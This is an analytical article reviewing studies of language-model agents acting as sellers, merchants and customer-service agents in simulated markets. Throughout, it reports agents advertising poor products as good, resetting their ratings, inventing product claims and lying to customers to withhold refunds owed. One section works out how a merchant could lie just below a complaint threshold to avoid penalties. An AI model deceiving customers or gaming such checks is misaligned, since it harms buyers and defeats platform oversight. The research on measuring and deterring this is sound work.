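A seller can earn $54 a round by passing off nine poor products as good, compared with $16 by selling four good ones honestly. Before paying, buyers see the advertised quality, the price, and how many good and bad ratings the seller has. They discover the real quality afterwards and rate the seller, but new ratings appear only after a delay. Later in the game, a seller can wipe its ratings and start again.

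In every round, Lei and colleagues asked each seller about five weaknesses of reputation systems, taken from Kerr and Cohen's marketplace. The sellers did not remember the questions afterwards.

| What the seller could choose to do | Share of answers choosing it |
|---|---|
| Sell poor products in the final round | 100% |
| Start again with a clean record after many bad ratings | 63% |
| Sell poor products at the start, when buyers know nothing | 43% |
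| Cut prices to build a high reputation quickly | 23% |
| Act dishonestly until the ratings appear | 16% |

These answers are weak evidence of what sellers would do. The question about the final round was hypothetical and came up in every round. The question about starting again told sellers that they had committed fraud, whether or not they had. An honest newcomer might cut its prices to become known, and sellers in this market couldn't set prices.

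The sellers' behavior is better evidence. In these runs, 26% of the products they listed were poor but advertised as good, and they wiped their ratings about 11 times per run, or about once per seller. Lei and colleagues call this exploitation autonomous, but the sellers' instructions explicitly allowed them to advertise any quality regardless of what they made, so the lies were not unprompted.

Bad ratings did not stop dishonest sellers from selling, because buyers had so much money that they bought every product on offer. A seller that cared only about profit would therefore have lied about every product in every round. The GPT-4o sellers may have lied less than that because their instructions said that a higher rating might attract more buyers. Their reasoning often discussed how to recover from bad ratings, and it discussed deception more in the last three rounds, when a good rating would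 soon be worthless.

### Deposits that sellers rarely had to forfeit

Lei and colleagues also ran the market with the $8 deposit mentioned earlier, which they call a warrant. A seller can stake it on a claim that a product is good, and a buyer that receives a poor product can pay $1 to challenge the claim and collect the deposit.

If buyers challenge a proportion p of false claims, a lie backed by a deposit earns the seller 6 − 8p dollars on average. When p is above 1/4, this is less than the $4 an honest seller earns. A buyer that has already seen the poor product should always challenge, because it gains $7 by doing so.

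| Average per run | Ratings only | Ratings and deposits |
|---|---|---|
| Products sold | 357 | 462 |
| Poor products sold as good | 46 | 14 |
| Sellers' total profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' total gain | $776 | $1,485 |

The remaining 14 lies earned the sellers $84, the full $6 each. Unless the published profits leave out forfeited deposits, each of these lies must have either carried no deposit or gone unchallenged. The deposits therefore seem to have worked mainly by influencing what sellers chose to make, with almost no punishment.

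A more calculating seller would have kept lying and offered no deposit, because these buyers bought everything. The deposit protects buyers fully only if they refuse any product advertised as good without one. If buyers were that wary and no deposits existed, they would buy only products advertised as poor, and trade in good ones would stop. The economist George Akerlof described this outcome in a 1970 article on the market for "lemons", or bad used cars.

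In another set of runs, sellers first saw a message about rising fees, a price war or an urgent debt. With ratings alone, they sold between seven and ten poor products as good per run. With deposits, they sold none after the message about fees, one after the message about debt and eight after the message about a price war. The effect of the messages is unclear because they changed no price or cost in the market, and sellers who saw them lied far less than sellers who did not. Each figure is an average of only five runs.

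### A penalty based on complaints

Platforms often can't enforce such a deposit, because only the seller can tell them where the cotton came from. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) proposes a penalty for this situation, where the platform sees only what share of a merchant's buyers complain.

Let f be the proportion of a merchant's added claims that are false, and r its reputation, from 0 to 1. The harm it does, H, is f multiplied by an exposure factor that grows with r, since a trusted merchant reaches more buyers. Some misled buyers complain, with probability p_det, and some satisfied buyers complain by mistake, with probability p_false. Apart from random variation, the complaint rate is

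D = p_det × H + p_false × (1 − H)

After each round, the merchant recovers a fraction ρ of its missing reputation and loses a penalty, P:

new r = r + ρ(1 − r) − P

Yang and colleagues have the platform ignore complaints up to a threshold, τ, set somewhat above p_false, because even an honest merchant gets some complaints. If the penalty were simply proportional to complaints, P = cD, an honest merchant's reputation would settle where the recovery equals the penalty, at 1 − c × p_false / ρ. With c = 1, p_false = 0.05 and ρ = 0.2, this is only 0.75.

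They also assume that buyers scrutinise a trusted merchant's claims less, so p_det falls as r rises and the same lie produces fewer complaints. To compensate, the platform multiplies the penalty by 1 + λr, where

λ = (p_det at r = 0) / (p_det at r = 1) − 1

The complete rule is

P = c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ)

In the simulations, λ was about 3.6 and τ was about 0.075. A fully trusted merchant therefore lost 4.6 times as much reputation as it would have at the base rate c for the same excess of complaints.

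The platform can estimate p_false from the merchants with the fewest complaints if nearly honest merchants are the largest group, which may not be true in a market where most merchants invent claims. The platform can't estimate λ from complaints, because it doesn't know which buyers were misled. Yang and colleagues assume a value for λ and suggest that audits could provide a better one, so a platform would still need to learn the truth about some products to set the penalty well.

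### When one lie stops paying

Yang and colleagues don't publish c or ρ, so the following case uses the values above (c = 1 and ρ = 0.2). A fully trusted merchant sells 100 units a round when honest, and its sales are proportional to its reputation. For one round, half of its added claims are false, which brings in 30 extra sales. Of its misled buyers, 20% complain. With the exposure factor at 1,

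D = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.125

P = 4.6 × (0.125 − 0.075) = 0.23

The merchant's reputation falls to 0.77. If it is honest from then on, only 5% of its buyers complain, so it receives no further penalty and regains a fifth of its missing reputation each round. It loses 23 sales in the next round, 18.4 in the one after that, and 115 in total if the market never closes. The lie loses the merchant more sales than it gains if at least two rounds remain. With one round left, the merchant gains 30 sales and loses 23, so lying is profitable, as it was for Lei and colleagues' sellers at the end of their market.

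Without the multiplier, the penalty would be 0.05 and the merchant would lose only 25 sales in total, so the lie would be profitable however long the market lasted.

### What happened in the simulated market

Yang and colleagues took the products from the real catalogues of 3,350 brands. They showed each merchant some of a product's true attributes and let it write the listing. Gemma-3-27B, Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash played the merchants.

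Telling merchants to list only genuine attributes had little effect. Under competitive pressure, 63% to 80% of the claims they added were false even with this instruction. But the instruction conflicted with those that created the pressure. One version of the pressure made beating competitors the merchant's only objective, and another told it to ignore "generic disclaimers", which it could have taken to include the request for honesty.

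Yang and colleagues judged each penalty by the share of buyers who were still misled and the share of sales honest merchants lost because of it. Their rule had the best combined result with all four models. Under this rule, honest merchants kept all their sales, compared with 96% under the beta reputation system and 89% under the same rule without the threshold.

The penalty protected buyers partly by reducing dishonest merchants' sales, but by itself it barely changed what merchants wrote. Merchants became more honest only when, after their reputation fell, a program also added a note that a change to their listing was hurting them and that they should reverse it. When the program repeated this advice in later rounds, the share of false claims fell by about 60 percentage points for the two models that invented the most, and by 17 and 34 points for the other two. A note of similar length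 about the listing's general organisation had almost no effect.

Yang and colleagues conclude that merchants became honest out of self-interest. But a merchant that simply obeyed the note would have behaved the same way, and the researchers didn't test the note on merchants that faced no penalty. The penalty may have made honesty more profitable without the models working this out for themselves. A platform also can't make merchants' owners add such a note, although an owner who was losing sales would have a reason to.

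### Noisy complaints and merchants that exploit the threshold

Chance alone can push a small honest merchant over the 7.5% complaint threshold. If it has 20 buyers and each complains by mistake with probability 0.05, it gets two or more complaints in 26% of rounds. Two complaints are a rate of 10%, so it loses reputation. An honest merchant with 1,000 buyers would almost never exceed the threshold by chance. A platform could avoid penalising small merchants unfairly by pooling complaints over several rounds, but it would then react more slowly to lies.

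A merchant that knows the threshold can also lie just enough to stay at it. If m is the margin by which τ exceeds p_false, so that τ = (1 + m) × p_false, a merchant with full exposure can lie without penalty up to

f = m × p_false / (p_det − p_false)

In the worked case m is 0.5, so a fully trusted merchant could invent one in six of its added claims indefinitely. Yang and colleagues calculate that such a merchant would cause harm of 0.023 in their standard market, 0.088 if only 30% of misled buyers complained, and 0.125 if mistaken complaints rose to 20%.

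These figures seem to leave out the lower scrutiny of trusted merchants that λ is meant to offset. If 30% of an unknown merchant's misled buyers complain, and a fully trusted merchant's misled buyers complain 4.6 times less often, only 6.5% of them complain. This is below the 7.5% threshold, so all of the trusted merchant's added claims could be false without any penalty. Multiplying the penalty has no effect here, because the penalty applies only to complaints above the threshold.

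Language models were bad at this strategy. Yang and colleagues told merchants to stay just below the threshold but did not tell them its value. Of the claims the merchants added, 47% to 77% were false, and the merchants soon lost their reputations. They still did harm of 0.24 to 0.35, far more than a merchant that judged the threshold correctly. The beta reputation system limited them about as well.

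Yang and colleagues didn't test whether rivals could harm an honest merchant with false complaints. If rivals in the worked case bought five of the merchant's 100 units and complained about all of them, the complaint rate would rise to about 9.75% and the merchant's reputation would fall by about 0.10. The merchant would lose about 50 sales by the time its reputation recovered. The multiplier makes this attack most effective against the most trusted merchants. As with Sen's lying witnesses, the platform would need some way to judge who is complaining.

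### Checking that the agent knew the truth

An agent that makes a false claim may be guessing rather than lying. The merchants in Yang and colleagues' study saw only some of a product's true attributes, so one that added "machine washable" may not have known the claim was false. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (August 2026) introduces KnownLieBench, a test that checks what an agent knows before counting its false claims as lies.

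The agent works in customer service for a company that would rather not give a customer something it owes, such as a refund to the customer's card. Here the helper lies to avoid giving help, whereas the requesters in earlier cases lied to get it. Debt collection, one of the eight kinds of service in the test, is closer to those cases because the agent tries to obtain a payment that the customer doesn't owe.

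Each case runs as follows:

1. The model reads the company's policy and the customer's record, and states what the customer is entitled to. The prompt says that no customer is present and that nothing is at stake.
2. If the answer is wrong, the researchers leave the case out of the lying rate.
3. If it is right, the same model talks to a simulated customer for up to ten turns. Its private instructions tell it to follow the policy accurately, give it a business reason to refuse, or tell it outright to refuse and make up an explanation.
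4. Another model, GPT-5.1, looks for false statements and quotes the worst one. A program counts a lie only if the agent really wrote the quoted words.

The policies are based on real laws and retailers' rules. The lying rate covers 64 cases in which the company owes the customer something. Another 48 cases test whether the models can recognise that the company is right to refuse.

The models' answers in step 1 were right in at least 89% of the cases where the company owed something. When instructed to follow the policy, the models made false statements in at most about 2% of conversations. Ignorance therefore explains few of the false statements they made when they had a reason to refuse.

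The check covers only the customer's entitlement. If an agent invents a processing fee, its earlier answer doesn't show what it believed about fees. To see how much this matters, the researchers recalculated the rates for 15 models, counting only lies from conversations in which the agent never told the customer about the entitlement. The rate fell from 22% to 15% when agents had an incentive, and from 63% to 52% when they were instructed to deceive. The stricter count may exclude some real lies, since an agent can say at first that no refund is available and later admit that one is.

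### Lying with an incentive and lying on instruction

Across all 18 models, agents lied in 24–25% of conversations when they had only an incentive to deceive and in about 69% when they were instructed to. Rates varied widely around these averages. The table shows some of the results for customers with medium initial trust.

| Model | Incentive only | Instruction to deceive |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |
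| Claude-Opus-4.8 | 2% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0% | 13% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 13% | 88% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 52% | 86% |

Gemini-2.5-Flash lied readily when told to, but much less often when it only had an incentive to lie. A company that tested only whether the model could deceive would overestimate how often it deceives without being told to.

When agents lied with only an incentive to do so, the researchers call the lies "emergent" because the instructions never mention lying. But in the refund cases, the agent's instructions were to avoid a cash refund "by any means available to you in the conversation". This comes close to permission to lie, so agents with a milder incentive might lie less.

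A rate near zero also doesn't guarantee that a model will treat customers fairly elsewhere. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* describes a simulated vending-machine business in which Claude Opus 5, a later model than the one in the table, ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. KnownLieBench wouldn't count this as lying, since ignoring a customer doesn't require a false statement.

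### What a trusting customer loses

Each simulated customer started with a trust level of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1, and kept its memory and current trust level through 14 consecutive cases. The table shows approximate averages for the 11 models that lied most when given only an incentive. A lie succeeded if the customer didn't notice it and didn't get what the company owed. In debt collection, it only had to go unnoticed.

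| Agent's instructions | Initial trust | Agent lied | Customer caught the lie | Lie succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive only | Low | 38% | 72% | 18% |
| Incentive only | High | 38% | 32% | 58% |
| Instruction to deceive | Low | 91% | 95% | 5% |
| Instruction to deceive | High | 91% | 57% | 43% |

Customers' initial trust barely changed how often agents lied to them, but trusting customers caught far fewer of the lies. Agents weren't told how trusting each customer was and could only guess from what it wrote, so the similar rates of lying don't show that agents would pass up the chance to exploit a customer they knew was trusting.

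The customers' instructions also account for much of the difference in detection. All the customers could look up the company's policy, but the researchers told the trusting ones to accept any plausible explanation and the suspicious ones to check claims often. The result is therefore better evidence of what a customer loses by not checking than of how trust affects people.

A customer's trust, t, changes after each case. Catching a lie lowers t by 0.10 + 0.45t, so a customer at 0.85 drops to about 0.37 and becomes suspicious. An honest conversation raises t by at least 0.10t(1 − t). At that minimum rate, the customer stays suspicious until ten honest conversations in a row bring t back above 0.6. A lie that the customer misses raises t by 0.01, so a customer that never checks comes to trust a liar more, like the helper in the postmen problem that recorded safe lies as good experiences.

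Customers that started out trusting often became suspicious after catching a lie, and then behaved more like the other group. The table may therefore understate the benefit of checking.

### How far the results apply to real markets

Results from markets of people may not carry over to language-model agents. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) compares the two in a market for expert services, such as car repairs. Four experts set prices, and four customers each choose an expert or stay out of the market. An expert can do too little work, do too much or charge for work it hasn't done, and the customer doesn't know what work was needed.

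With GPT-5.1 in every role, letting customers recognise experts they had dealt with before had only small and inconsistent effects on fraud over 16 rounds, and these effects were less stable than in earlier experiments with people. Customers looked mainly at whether prices were low and largely ignored which treatment would earn the expert more. Experts almost stopped cheating when they were instructed to care about customers' welfare. When experts had to solve the customer's problem, as under a liability law, all customers took part even in a single round.

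A reputation system that relies on buyers avoiding dishonest sellers would work poorly with customers like these. Lei and colleagues didn't test this, because their buyers could afford everything. Their finding about the final round has some support from real trade, in a study of eBay they cite, in which negative feedback rose by 44% before sellers left the site.

*Market Design Interventions for Safer Agentic AI* (Mehta, Nichols and colleagues, 2025) also supports the use of deposits. In its experiment, 250 people took part in about 5,000 rounds of product sales, and staked claims limited deceptive selling. In both experiments, false claims were easy to disprove. Deposits should work less well for a claim such as "organic", which is harder for a buyer to test at home than "fully waterproof".

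Yang and colleagues designed their penalty for claims that buyers can't easily check, and their product data are the most realistic of the three studies. But an equation generates the buyers' complaints. Real buyers who never find out that the cotton isn't organic won't complain about it, so p_det is close to zero however much they have lost. For such claims, a platform would probably have to inspect some products itself.

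KnownLieBench is the easiest of the three to apply. A company already has its policies and customer records, so it could run the same test on its own agent before any customer talks to it. A company that profits from its agent's lies has little reason to run the test, so a regulator or consumer group might have to. The test can't show how many real customers would lose a refund to a lying agent, because the customers in it follow instructions about how trusting to be.
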